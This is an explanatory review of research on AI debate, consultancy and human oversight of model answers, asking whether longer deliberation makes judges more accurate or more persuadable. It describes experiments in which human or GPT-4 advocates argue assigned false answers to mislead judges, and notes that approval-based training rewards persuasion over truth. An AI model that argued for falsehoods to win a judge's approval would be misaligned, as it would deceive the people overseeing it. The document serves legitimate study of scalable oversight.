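# Does longer deliberation make human judges more accurate or easier to persuade?

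## What longer deliberation adds, and how to tell accuracy from persuasion

AI companies train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare several answers a model has given to the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer. The developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model therefore produces more of what the raters approved of. As Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a preference can reflect an answer's length, its persuasiveness, or its agreement with what the rater already thought, as well as its truth.

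Training needs many of these ratings, so raters mostly work fast. Researchers check these quick verdicts against slower ones. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) suggests identifying good judges partly by comparing their verdicts with those of "people given more time to think". *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) draws its test questions from a set that most readers answered incorrectly when they had 45 seconds of access to a story, but every reader answered correctly without a time limit.

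People disagree about whether slow verdicts deserve this trust. Irving and Askell describe the purest form of the trusting view, which defines the right answer as whatever a person would say given access to all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium, and Irving and Askell add that its behaviour with actual humans is subtle. A real reviewer who spends an hour on an answer instead of a minute has more chances to notice a mistake, but may also spend most of that hour reading an argument defending the mistake.

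### Five things "longer" can mean

A judge, here, is the person who decides which answer is right, and deliberation is everything the judge does between first seeing the question and giving a final verdict. It can grow in at least five ways:

- The judge gets more time on the same material. Nothing new comes in; the judge rereads and thinks.
- The judge gets more access to evidence, such as the text that the question is about or verified quotations from it.
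- The judge reads more argument, from someone who wants a particular verdict. Argument may carry evidence with it, but it need not.
- The judge gets the chance to ask questions. In an informal trial that Irving and Askell describe, a layperson sided with the liar because of a simple misreading of the question, which the honest side never noticed. For the next trial they let a judge ask questions throughout.
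- The judge talks with other judges, who may hold opinions but have no assigned side.

Experiments tend to add several of these at once, which makes their results hard to compare. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions, but Michael and colleagues found that debates did help with questions from the same collection. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) list possible explanations in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. In the later experiment, judges chose when to end the debate, could question the debaters, and could not read any of the story, whereas the earlier judges had a brief look at it. Any of these differences might account for the disagreement. Even one extra exchange in the later experiment combined up to 1,500 characters of new argument, up to 500 of them quoted verbatim from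 the hidden story, with another chance for the judge to ask questions.

A study can separate the effect of reading a debate from the effect of discussing it by asking judges for a verdict at each stage. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), groups of judges answered before reading a debate, after reading it, and after discussing it.

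### The case for debate

An advocate is a person or model assigned to argue for one answer, whether or not it is true. In a debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers before a judge. In a consultancy, the judge hears only one advocate, and the experimenter assigns that advocate the true answer half the time. A round is an exchange in which each advocate speaks once.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the idea of supervising AI systems through debate. Two AI agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human then judges which agent gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards each agent only for winning. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

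Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after any of these statements might have felt sure, but the favoured destination would have changed with each reply. Irving and colleagues therefore want the debate to continue until one agent sees no way left to change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels sure earlier. The example supports longer deliberation when the extra time is spent on replies from an opponent who gains by finding flaws.

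A mathematical example shows how much such replies could help a weak judge. Suppose Alice announces how many prime numbers there are below about a billion, which the judge cannot check. She must also announce the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, and Bob names it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat the process. After about thirty splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only needs to test whether it is prime. A judge who can do only quick computations (ones whose length grows polynomially with the size of the question) can use a single agent's answer to settle problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check. Each further round lets the judge settle problems one level higher in complexity. With polynomially many rounds, the judge can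 settle anything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation runs.

The theorem assumes that both agents play optimally and that the judge is an algorithm with no opinions of its own. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies only. They worry that if Alice opens with a falsehood that a human judge already believes, Bob may have no argument that works. Irving and Askell worry that debate can amplify a judge's weaknesses as well as their strengths. A judge who can follow a correction gets better through debate, while one who welcomes flattering evidence gives the agents a reason to supply more of it. They guess that debate helps above some threshold of judging ability and hurts below it, but they admit that this threshold is only an intuition.

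They therefore called for testing debate on people, starting without any AI and with humans in all three roles. The experimenter must know the true answer and the judge must not, the false answer must be plausible, and the advocates must know more than the judge. Experimenters often create this information asymmetry by letting only the advocates read a source text. In the original game, Irving and colleagues let both agents choose their answers, even the same one, but in most of the experiments one advocate is told to defend a false answer. These experiments measure whether judges catch an assigned lie, but they don't test whether agents trained on the verdicts would learn to be honest.

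The comparison is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues designed as a worst-case version of RLHF. One non-expert talks with one unreliable expert, and nobody challenges what the expert says. This is harsher than ordinary RLHF because a real model may well be right more than half the time.

### Accuracy, pull and reversals

Suppose that an advocate argues for the true answer in half the cases and for a false one in the other half. Write a₁ for the rate at which the judge accepts the advocated answer when it is true, and a₀ for the rate when it is false. The judge is right when accepting a true case or rejecting a false one, so

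accuracy = ½ × a₁ + ½ × (1 − a₀) = ½ + (a₁ − a₀)/2.

The difference a₁ − a₀ is the judge's discrimination, and accuracy depends on nothing else. How often the judge goes along with the advocate, rightly or wrongly, is a different quantity. Call it pull:

pull = (a₁ + a₀)/2.

Here is an invented example with 100 true cases and 100 false ones.

| Deliberation | True cases accepted | False cases accepted | Accuracy | Pull |
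|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quick look | 60 | 40 | 60% | 50% |
| An hour of the advocate's argument | 75 | 55 | 60% | 65% |
| An hour of argument plus the source text | 85 | 45 | 70% | 65% |

The hour of argument alone leads the judge to accept 15 more true claims and 15 more false ones, so accuracy doesn't change. When the judge can also consult the source text, the judge accepts 25 more true claims and only 5 more false ones, so accuracy improves. The advocate persuades the judge 65% of the time in both cases, so that rate alone can't show whether accuracy improved. RLHF has roughly the same problem, because it rewards answers that people approve of, whether or not those answers are true.

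Accuracy depends partly on pull. A judge who accepts everything has a pull of 100% and is right half the time. At a pull of 65%, accuracy can be at most 85%, which a judge reaches by accepting every true case and 30% of the false ones. Some rise in pull is harmless or even welcome if the judge started out too suspicious, but past a certain point it must reduce accuracy.

In a debate, pull has to be measured for a specific side. Every verdict accepts one advocate and rejects the other, so their average win rate is always 50%. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, have one model argue each answer in turn against the same opponent. They take the model's average win rate as its persuasiveness, which is the same thing as pull and requires no answer key. Liu and colleagues instead measure pull toward an advocate whose speeches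 they rewrote. In detective-story debates, they added jargon or logical fallacies, for instance, sometimes for the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes for the side accusing an innocent suspect. If the rewriting moves judges toward the rewritten side by the same amount in both cases, it has increased pull without improving accuracy.

Psychologists make a similar distinction in signal detection theory between criterion, which is how readily someone says yes, and discriminability, which is how well they tell the two kinds of case apart. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) applies both measures to 14 AI judges. Adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer lowered the judges' rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points on average, and a deliberately persuasive explanation had no larger effect (12.5 points). This drop alone doesn't show whether the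 judges became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or just readier to accept any answer, so the experiment also included items on which the candidate answer was correct.

When an experiment records a verdict at the start and another at the end, accuracy can be broken down in a second way:

change in accuracy = share of judges who switch from false to true − share who switch from true to false.

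Carro and colleagues asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after either a debate or a consultancy, in which a lone advocate argued. In the debate condition, 20.65% of judges switched to the right answer and 4.35% switched away from it, raising accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy, 20.00% switched to the right answer and 22.50% switched away, and accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change well within chance. Similar shares of judges were corrected in both conditions, but of those who began with the right answer, roughly one in ten abandoned it after the debate, compared with more than four in ten after the consultancy. More people changed their minds in the consultancy, so how often people change their minds is a poor guide to how much they learned.

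### Confidence

Deliberation can also change how sure judges are without changing their verdicts. A judge is well calibrated when stated confidence matches the judge's record: of the verdicts given at 80% confidence, about 80% turn out right. Michael and colleagues measure the mismatch by sorting verdicts into bands ten points wide and averaging the gap between confidence and the share correct. Their judges were overconfident in the top band, where they claimed 90% or more. Calibration is not accuracy. A judge who answers "50%" to every two-way question, and is right half the time, is perfectly calibrated and of no use to anyone. What good calibration provides is a way to sort verdicts, so that a developer can keep the confident ones and send the rest back for another look. Persuasion spoils the sorting when it raises confidence and leaves accuracy behind. In the consultancy of Carro and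 colleagues, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy slipped slightly. (The scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, so 73 is not a probability; the telling part is that confidence rose and accuracy did not.)

### Why model judges cannot stand in for people

Verdicts from language models could not replace the more expensive human ones in the data of Carro and colleagues, who analysed 507 human verdicts and more than 75,000 from models. Debate made people more accurate, but its effect on models varied. When no belief had been implanted beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, debate helped both kinds of judge, but people were still more accurate than models in every set-up.

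One reason may be that models that begin at 85% had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so a debate could teach them little and might confuse them. Carro and colleagues tried to offset this by instructing models to hold a false belief, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A change of verdict may therefore show how a model weighs two conflicting instructions and reveal very little about persuasion. Speaking order and argument length also swayed model judges, so Khan and colleagues had to run every debate twice, with the order swapped, and cap the word count. Deliberation time has barely any equivalent in models. The nearest is the amount of text a model writes before it answers.

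Models can still help prepare a human experiment. Liu and colleagues had six models read each rewritten debate, and kept the debate only if at least one model moved toward the rewritten side and none moved away. They then recruited 400 people to test how the rewritten debates affected human judges.

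## More time, with and without more evidence

Extra time makes a verdict more accurate only if the judge finds reasons they missed at first and most of those reasons support the correct verdict.

### Counting pieces of evidence

Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that the judge weighs several pieces of evidence, each of which points to the right answer with probability p. The pieces are independent: if one of them misleads, the next is no more likely to mislead. The judge sides with the majority. With five pieces, the judge is right if at least three point the right way:

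accuracy = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

| Pieces of evidence | Accuracy at p = 0.6 | Accuracy at p = 0.5 | Accuracy at p = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 45% |
| 5 | 68% | 50% | 41% |
| 25 | 85% | 50% | 31% |

If each piece of evidence has a probability p = 0.6 of pointing to the right answer, judges become more accurate as they consider more pieces. At p = 0.45, considering more pieces makes them less accurate than if they had stopped after one. The probability can easily fall below 0.5. An advocate defending a false answer picks out the passages that favour it, and a judge with a mistaken belief about the subject reads ambiguous facts as support for that belief.

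A real set of questions contains both kinds. If half of them have p = 0.6 and half have p = 0.45, average accuracy rises from 52.5% with one piece of evidence to 54.5% with five and 58% with twenty-five. Longer deliberation then appears to help modestly, even though it makes the judge much less accurate on half of the questions.

The calculation doesn't hold when the pieces of evidence aren't independent, as when a judge rereads the same text. A judge who reads one paragraph five times and gets the same impression each time has one piece of evidence, so accuracy stays at 60%, but confidence may rise. If the judge starts at even odds and treats the five impressions as separate, each one multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and they end at about 7.6 to 1. The judge is then 88% sure but right only 60% of the time. Rereading can still improve accuracy if the judge notices a "not" they missed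 the first time or remembers a relevant fact, but extra time that produces no new detail adds only confidence.

### Thinking again about the same headline

Psychologists who study belief in false news have run some of the cleanest tests of giving people more time with the same material. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) recruited 1,012 people online and showed each person 16 headlines that had appeared on social media. Half were true and half false, and each half had equal numbers favouring Republicans and Democrats. Participants said whether each headline accurately described a real event.

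Most participants answered twice about each headline. The first time, they had seven seconds and had to remember a pattern of five dots on a four-by-four grid while answering, which left them little attention to spare. They then saw the headline again and answered with no dots and no deadline. A separate group answered only once, with no deadline.

After reflecting, people accepted fewer false headlines and about as many true ones, so discrimination rose and pull fell. The gap in acceptance between true and false headlines grew by 0.36 on the log-odds scale (95% interval 0.20 to 0.52).

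Since nothing new appeared on the screen, the improvement had to come from what people already knew or from reading more carefully. Careful reading may matter more than it seems, because Bago and colleagues set the deadline at seven seconds, the average reading time in a pre-test, which probably cut short the reading of slower participants. They also removed the memory task when they removed the deadline. The experiment therefore measures what people gain from enough time and undivided attention, which isn't quite the same as what they gain from extra time when they already had enough.

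People who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose tempting first answer is wrong, were better at telling true headlines from false ones even when hurried. Their advantage was larger without a deadline.

The early verdict also affected the final one. In a pre-test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines, those who answered quickly and then reconsidered were still worse at telling true headlines from false ones than those who never had to hurry. The same happened in the main experiment with headlines that went against people's politics, but not with headlines that suited them. A reviewer who starts from a rushed verdict and then takes an hour may therefore not reach the same verdict as an unhurried reviewer.

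### When reasoning defends a side

Some psychologists expect reflection to do harm on political questions. They think people use reasoning to protect their own group's positions, so better reasoners are better at defending what they already believed. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* illustrates the idea with invented crime figures. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control (75%) than of those without it (84%), but a quick reader compares 223 with 107 and concludes that gun control increases crime.

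A numerate opponent of gun control might stop at the first comparison because it gives the answer they want, while a numerate supporter has a reason to keep going and work out the percentages. If so, skill with numbers would push the two sides further apart. Bago and colleagues cite work by Kahan and colleagues, who found that highly numerate people were more polarised over climate change and gun control, and that their reading of data depended more on whether the data suited their views.

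But the headline experiment did not support the idea that more time makes this worse. People believed headlines from their own side more readily, and to about the same degree before and after reflection (the estimated change in partisan bias was 0.004 on the log-odds scale, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.17). The two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other, because Kahan and colleagues compared more and less numerate people rather than varying how much time the same people had. More numerate people may also differ in education or in how closely they follow politics.

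Later work has cast doubt on the numeracy result. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test on five contentious issues with a large, nationally representative sample of Americans. People read a table more accurately when its result suited their politics, but more numerate people were more accurate whether the result suited them or not. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, higher numeracy was again associated with less lopsided reading of two fictitious studies, but the data were inconclusive about whether numeracy changed the bias towards a person's own attitude. Political bias seems to lower p for unwelcome truths, while numeracy seems to raise p for welcome and unwelcome truths alike. A biased judge can still benefit from thinking longer, so long as p stays above one half.

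Later tests of time pressure have given mixed results. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, people rated current headlines on their phones during the day. A seven-second limit made them rate false news as more accurate but didn't change their ratings of true news, the same pattern Bago and colleagues found. The hurried participants more often called false headlines "somewhat" or "extremely" likely to be accurate, so they weren't merely moving toward the middle of the scale.

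*Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* reports that a time limit did not reliably change how credible people found headlines, even though they felt they had less time to think. The limit was a mild 20 seconds, and the experimenters had picked true and false headlines that readers found about equally credible. Extra thought can do little to help readers who know nothing about the event and get no clues from the wording.

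### Forty-five seconds or the whole story

Most of what people are asked to check in AI supervision takes longer to read than a headline, so extra time can also let judges see evidence they would miss in a hurry. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) measured the difference this makes in *QuALITY*, while building a reading test for language models. Michael and colleagues later took their debate questions from this test, which has 6,737 four-option questions about stories and articles that average roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments).

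Five readers tried each question under time pressure. They could study the question and options for as long as they liked, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for a keyword, and five more seconds to choose an answer. Other readers worked through a whole passage and all of its questions with no time limit.

The hurried readers were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Pang and colleagues measured unhurried performance by giving each of 367 questions to three new readers, whose majority answer was right 93.5% of the time.

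A few features of the design inflate that gap. The 93.5% comes from pooling three readers, while the 48.2% is for individuals. Individual unhurried readers agreed with the official answers 91.2% of the time, which is a closer comparison, but their own votes had helped to set those answers. The official answer was the one that most unhurried readers and the question's writer gave. Pang and colleagues also discarded questions that had no majority answer or that most readers found ambiguous, so unhurried readers were bound to do well on the rest. The question writers also earned a bonus for each question that most hurried readers got wrong and unhurried readers got right.

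The hard subset contains the 3,360 questions that most of the five hurried readers got wrong, almost exactly half of the test. Because the questions were selected this way, hurried readers' low scores on them are not independent evidence that time helps. Some of their errors were also bad luck. If each hurried reader has an even chance of answering a question correctly, most of the five will get it wrong half of the time. Five new hurried readers would therefore do somewhat better on the same questions. The scores of unhurried readers, who had read the story, are more informative. They scored 89.1% on the hard subset and 97.0% on the rest, a much smaller gap than for hurried readers, who hadn't read it.

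Even after these deductions, a gap of more than 40 points is too large to explain away. The unhurried readers also took less time than it might seem. They spent 50 to 60 minutes on a passage with 20 questions, and read the story once for all 20. That is at most three minutes per question, including some extra questions about each item's quality.

Practice also seemed to help. Hurried readers scored 39.5% in the first round of data collection and 58.4% in the last, though the time limit stayed at 45 seconds. Pang and colleagues think the readers had learned better ways to search.

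### Ninety seconds, with quotations or with arguments

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tried having other people read the whole story on the judge's behalf, using a draft version of the same test. They hired 14 writers to read the stories and argue for one of two answers, sometimes the true one and sometimes a tempting false one. Each case had an argument of up to 500 characters and one to three quotations of up to 250 characters. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if the answer was false, since a false answer is harder to defend.

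The judges were 194 online workers. They could take as long as they liked to read the question and both answers, and then had 90 seconds with the story. In one condition they saw only the story. In another they also saw the quotations for both answers, and could click a quotation to jump to its place in the story. In the last they saw the arguments as well. Each judge worked in every condition but never saw the same question twice.

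| What the judge saw | Median time used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Story only | 69 seconds | 68.0% |
| Story and quotations | 54 seconds | 73.3% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 57 seconds | 71.7% |

The accuracy figures are for the half of the questions whose false answer had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers. The ordering was the same for the other half. Quotations made judges both faster and more accurate, but adding arguments to them brought no clear benefit. The quotations helped even though half of them came from someone arguing for a false answer. Even those were real lines from the story, and clicking on one took the judge to the surrounding text.

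In a survey, judges who reported reading the quotations were more accurate than those who didn't, but whether they reported reading the arguments made no difference. Of 91 respondents, 21 had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after being misled. Their caution was sensible, but it means the experiment partly measured what happens when people ignore the arguments.

Some of the arguments' influence was unrelated to which answer was true. For every ten extra words in an argument, judges became about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, though arguments for true answers were no longer than arguments for false ones. Each additional quotation raised that likelihood by about four points. So the amount of evidence can itself persuade judges, even in an experiment where evidence raises accuracy on average.

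In one of two analyses of time, Parrish and colleagues compared judges with one another and found no reliable link between a judge's average time and average accuracy. That comparison is weak evidence of how more time would affect any particular judge. Slow judges might be careful people who gain from the extra seconds, or weak readers who need them just to keep up, and a mixture of the two would produce no correlation.

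They also varied the time limit in a pilot with 55 workers. They raised it from 60 seconds to 90 for some questions after several workers said they didn't have enough time to read the arguments, and later to 120 for others. Accuracy barely changed. The main text describes "virtually no difference" and a slight drop in accuracy from 90 to 120 seconds, while the appendix describes a small gain, clearest for judges who saw only the story. The longer limits also came in later rounds, when the workers had more practice, so even a small gain might not be due to the extra time.

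An extra minute helped much less than an unhurried reading, partly because many judges stopped before their time ran out. In the main experiment, the median judge submitted an answer 20 to 35 seconds before the deadline. An extra minute also covers little of the story. At 250 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, it covers a twentieth of a 5,000-word story, which takes 20 minutes to read. That adds almost no useful evidence unless the judge happens to land on the right paragraph, which a good quotation would point to directly.

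The arguments may also have failed because the two sides never replied to each other, so nobody pointed out what was wrong with a misleading case. A follow-up study added counter-arguments. The experiment does show that ten seconds with the right passage can help a judge more than a minute of looking for it.

### Half an hour outside one's own field

Reading comprehension is a favourable case, because almost anyone who finds the right passage can understand it. GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, lacks that advantage. Rein and colleagues had specialists write the questions so that the answers would be hard to find by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34% right, while people who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the field got 65%,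 or 74% after discounting questions on which they later recognised a mistake of their own. The people from outside the field had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%.

The outsiders had far more time than the hurried readers in QuALITY, and they could search the whole web. But they lacked the training to tell which pages were relevant to the question and what followed from them. The evidence they found led them to the right answer only slightly more often than chance.

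The design again exaggerates the contrast somewhat, since the questions were meant to be hard to answer by searching. The popular "Diamond" subset of 198 questions guarantees the contrast, as the hard subset of QuALITY does, because it keeps only questions that both expert checkers got right and most outsiders got wrong. These results also don't show how accuracy changed over the half hour. The outsiders may have learned all they could in five minutes, or they may still have been making slow progress when they stopped.

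### Twenty minutes of checking an AI's answer

People who check an AI's work usually start from its answer, which changes how they search. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave each of 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer, with a warning that the model was usually but not always right, and revised their estimate. After that, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, and gave a final estimate. The research took about 16 hours per person in total.

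GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After two working days of research, the participants were right on 74%, slightly less than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer unread. A second group, who also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, were right on 73%, which was not a significant difference.

To beat that person, a reviewer must reject false answers at more than three times the rate of true ones, because there are three true answers for every false one. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 10% of the true answers must catch 30% of the false ones to break even. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the required ratio is 19 to 1. So as models improve, it becomes harder for a non-expert's research to increase accuracy. But accepting every answer is not oversight, because it catches no mistakes.

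The estimates show that searching made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so searching helped them somewhat to tell the two apart, but this effect was weaker than the general shift towards the AI's answer.

Average scores can hide this. The odds that participants gave to the correct answer roughly doubled during the research stage. But their average odds would have risen even if they had learned nothing and simply relied more on GPT-4 every time, because three-quarters of that movement would have been towards the truth.

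Participants' explanations suggest how it happened. One wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and took this as a reason to trust it. Failing to find an error is good evidence that an answer is right only if the searcher would probably have found one. A layperson researching surgery would often miss an error. The search also breaks the independence assumption, since someone who looks up an AI's claims tends to find pages that cover the same points from the same angle.

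The lists of research questions didn't fix this. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, specialists judged that only 39% of the suggestions would help a non-expert towards the right answer. Some suggestions therefore led people to spend their 20 minutes on matters that couldn't reveal the mistake. In the first of two waves of participants, those with the lists did worse than those without.

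Recchia and colleagues had no group that researched the questions without seeing an AI answer, and none with more or less time. Their experiment shows that 20 minutes was not enough to do better than simply trusting the AI, but it can't show that 20 minutes was worse than five. They also looked for a link between effort and accuracy in data from an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people questioned a language model before answering. On factual exam questions, conversations that ended in wrong answers were longer, averaging 5.6 human turns compared with 4.5 for right answers. They found no significant relationship on QuALITY questions. The longer conversations may not have caused the errors, because people probably talk longer about questions they find hard. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise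 accepted the model's.

### Ten minutes with a court file

AI help can work much better when the reviewer can check it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles. A company that sues over a debt can ask the court for a default judgment, an uncontested ruling in its favour, if the defendant never responds. Defendants respond in only 6% of these debt cases. When they don't, the reviewer reads only the company's file, much like the judge in a consultancy, although most of the claims are sound.

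Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have blocked the judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% needed a correction before judgment. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had a blocking defect, and the court had not turned down any of them.

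For the experiment, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with at most ten minutes per case. Half worked alone. The others had an assistant built on GPT-4.1 that gave a recommendation on each requirement and linked it to a quotation or table in the file. On average, the assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on each requirement and took 25.9% less time.

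The gains were largest where a reviewer had to hunt through many pages for a particular fact.

| Requirement | Working alone | With the assistant | Assistant by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, within the legal time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance of the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

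The assistant saved time when students compared two amounts, which takes little searching, but it hardly changed their accuracy. In the other rows, assisted students did as well as the assistant or slightly better. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students had judged correctly.

The assistant seems to have improved discrimination without changing pull. For defects serious enough to block a judgment, students without it accepted 82% of the sound cases and 27% of the defective ones, while students with it accepted 91% and 18%. Discrimination rose from 55 to 73 points, and pull was 54.5% in both groups. The figures for defective cases need caution because only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a blocking defect, so the drop from 27% to 18% is a single review. The evidence is somewhat firmer for defects that should have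 reduced the award, of which unassisted students caught 11 of 18 and assisted students caught 17.

Working alone, the students caught 8 of the 11 blocking defects they saw, while the court had missed all six in its sample. The students had ten minutes rather than four, but they also worked from an explicit checklist, which isn't standard practice at the court, and they knew that researchers were testing them. Worledge and colleagues kept the limit at ten minutes throughout, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra time from that of the checklist. When the ten minutes ran out, the website marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied, so a shortage of time could lead a reviewer to accept a claim by default.

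### What a longer review can and cannot supply

Lack of time limits accuracy when judges would recognise the deciding evidence but haven't reached it yet. This is true of someone with 45 seconds and a long story, and probably of a court attorney with four minutes and 55 pages. A longer deadline can help such a judge, and so can someone who points to the right page. Either can partly replace the other, and pointing to the page often takes less time. But how much it helps depends on who does the pointing, because a judge who sees only the pages an advocate has picked may never see the one that matters.

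When judges stop well before the deadline, a longer one probably won't help. They may lack evidence, as when nothing in a headline shows whether the event happened, or they may not know where to look. They may also have stopped too soon because they were overconfident, and asking them to check a particular passage could reveal this.

Lack of skill is harder to fix. The non-experts who attempted GPQA could consult as much published science as they wanted, and still scored about 30 points below the specialists. Before paying for longer reviews, a developer can test for this by giving a few specialists the same questions, sources and time as the non-experts. If the specialists do much better, the non-experts lack expertise. More time might still allow some of them to learn what they need, but half an hour was not enough for GPQA, and none of these experiments gave people days or weeks to study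 a subject before judging it.

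## One advocate or two, when the judge starts with no opinion

Judges who can't find the deciding evidence themselves need someone else to bring it, and that person may want a particular verdict. Anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in this position, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens to a consultancy. The effect of adding an opposing advocate is easiest to see when judges start with no opinion, because they have no earlier belief to defend.

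### Human advocates and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, who took turns as advocates and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. The questions came from the hard subset of QuALITY and concerned old science-fiction stories, so general knowledge barely helped. The researchers also left out questions that could be answered from a sentence or two of the story. Judges chose between the true answer and the false one that earlier readers had found most tempting.

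The judge began each session by reading the question and giving a probability for each answer. In 91% of debates, this first estimate lay between 45% and 55%. Two advocates who had read the story then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge and the advocates took turns until the judge chose to stop. An advocate could write 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations. The website highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew they appeared in the story. It also held back each speech until both were ready, because dishonest advocates often took longer to write theirs.

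In a consultancy, the lone advocate had twice as much space for both argument and quotations as each debater, so one round could hold as much material as a round of debate. The judge knew which answer the consultant was defending but not whether it was true.

Judges competed on a leaderboard for the best average score, calculated from the probability p that they finally gave to the true answer:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge asked to continue).

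This rule gives judges a reason to report what they believe and to continue only if they expect to learn enough from another round. The advocates also competed, and their score was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to their answer.

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions. The judges were always human, but in some sessions GPT-4 played the advocates.

| Advocates | Human judges' accuracy in debate | Human judges' accuracy in consultancy |
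|---|---|---|
| Human | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

With human advocates, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues used the advocates' ratings of the questions to estimate that even a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5%, because some questions were flawed. Judges in the debates came fairly close to that ceiling.

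With so few sessions, the size of the advantage is uncertain, and a rough 95% interval runs from about zero to about 20 points. The mix of participants also differed between debate and consultancy, because Michael and colleagues didn't add consultancy until June 2023, four months after the debates began. After they allowed for differences between judges, the result was barely significant (p = 0.0487). Those differences were large. The two best judges, both researchers on the project, were right in all 36 human debates they judged, while the other judges were right in about 80% of theirs.

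Some readers thought this was weak support for calling debate promising, since only one comparison between conditions was significant. Julian Michael, the paper's first author, replied that human debate against human consultancy was the comparison they had cared about from the start. He added that each debate took about two person-hours, which kept the sample small.

Debate did better than consultancy even though human debaters revealed less of the story to judges, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8% for human consultants. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when a well-informed opponent has had the chance to refute it and couldn't. Consultants have no opponent, so they must rely on quotations to support their claims.

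The judges' mistakes fit this explanation, though there were only about 25 wrong verdicts in each condition. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that ended in one, the honest advocate had not presented important evidence when it was needed, and in 38% the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side (a session could have more than one cause). More careful judges and better honest advocates could prevent many of the errors in debate. It is harder to see how a judge in a consultancy could reliably find a passage that a dishonest consultant wants to hide, since only the consultant has read the story.

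### What a lone advocate does to the verdict

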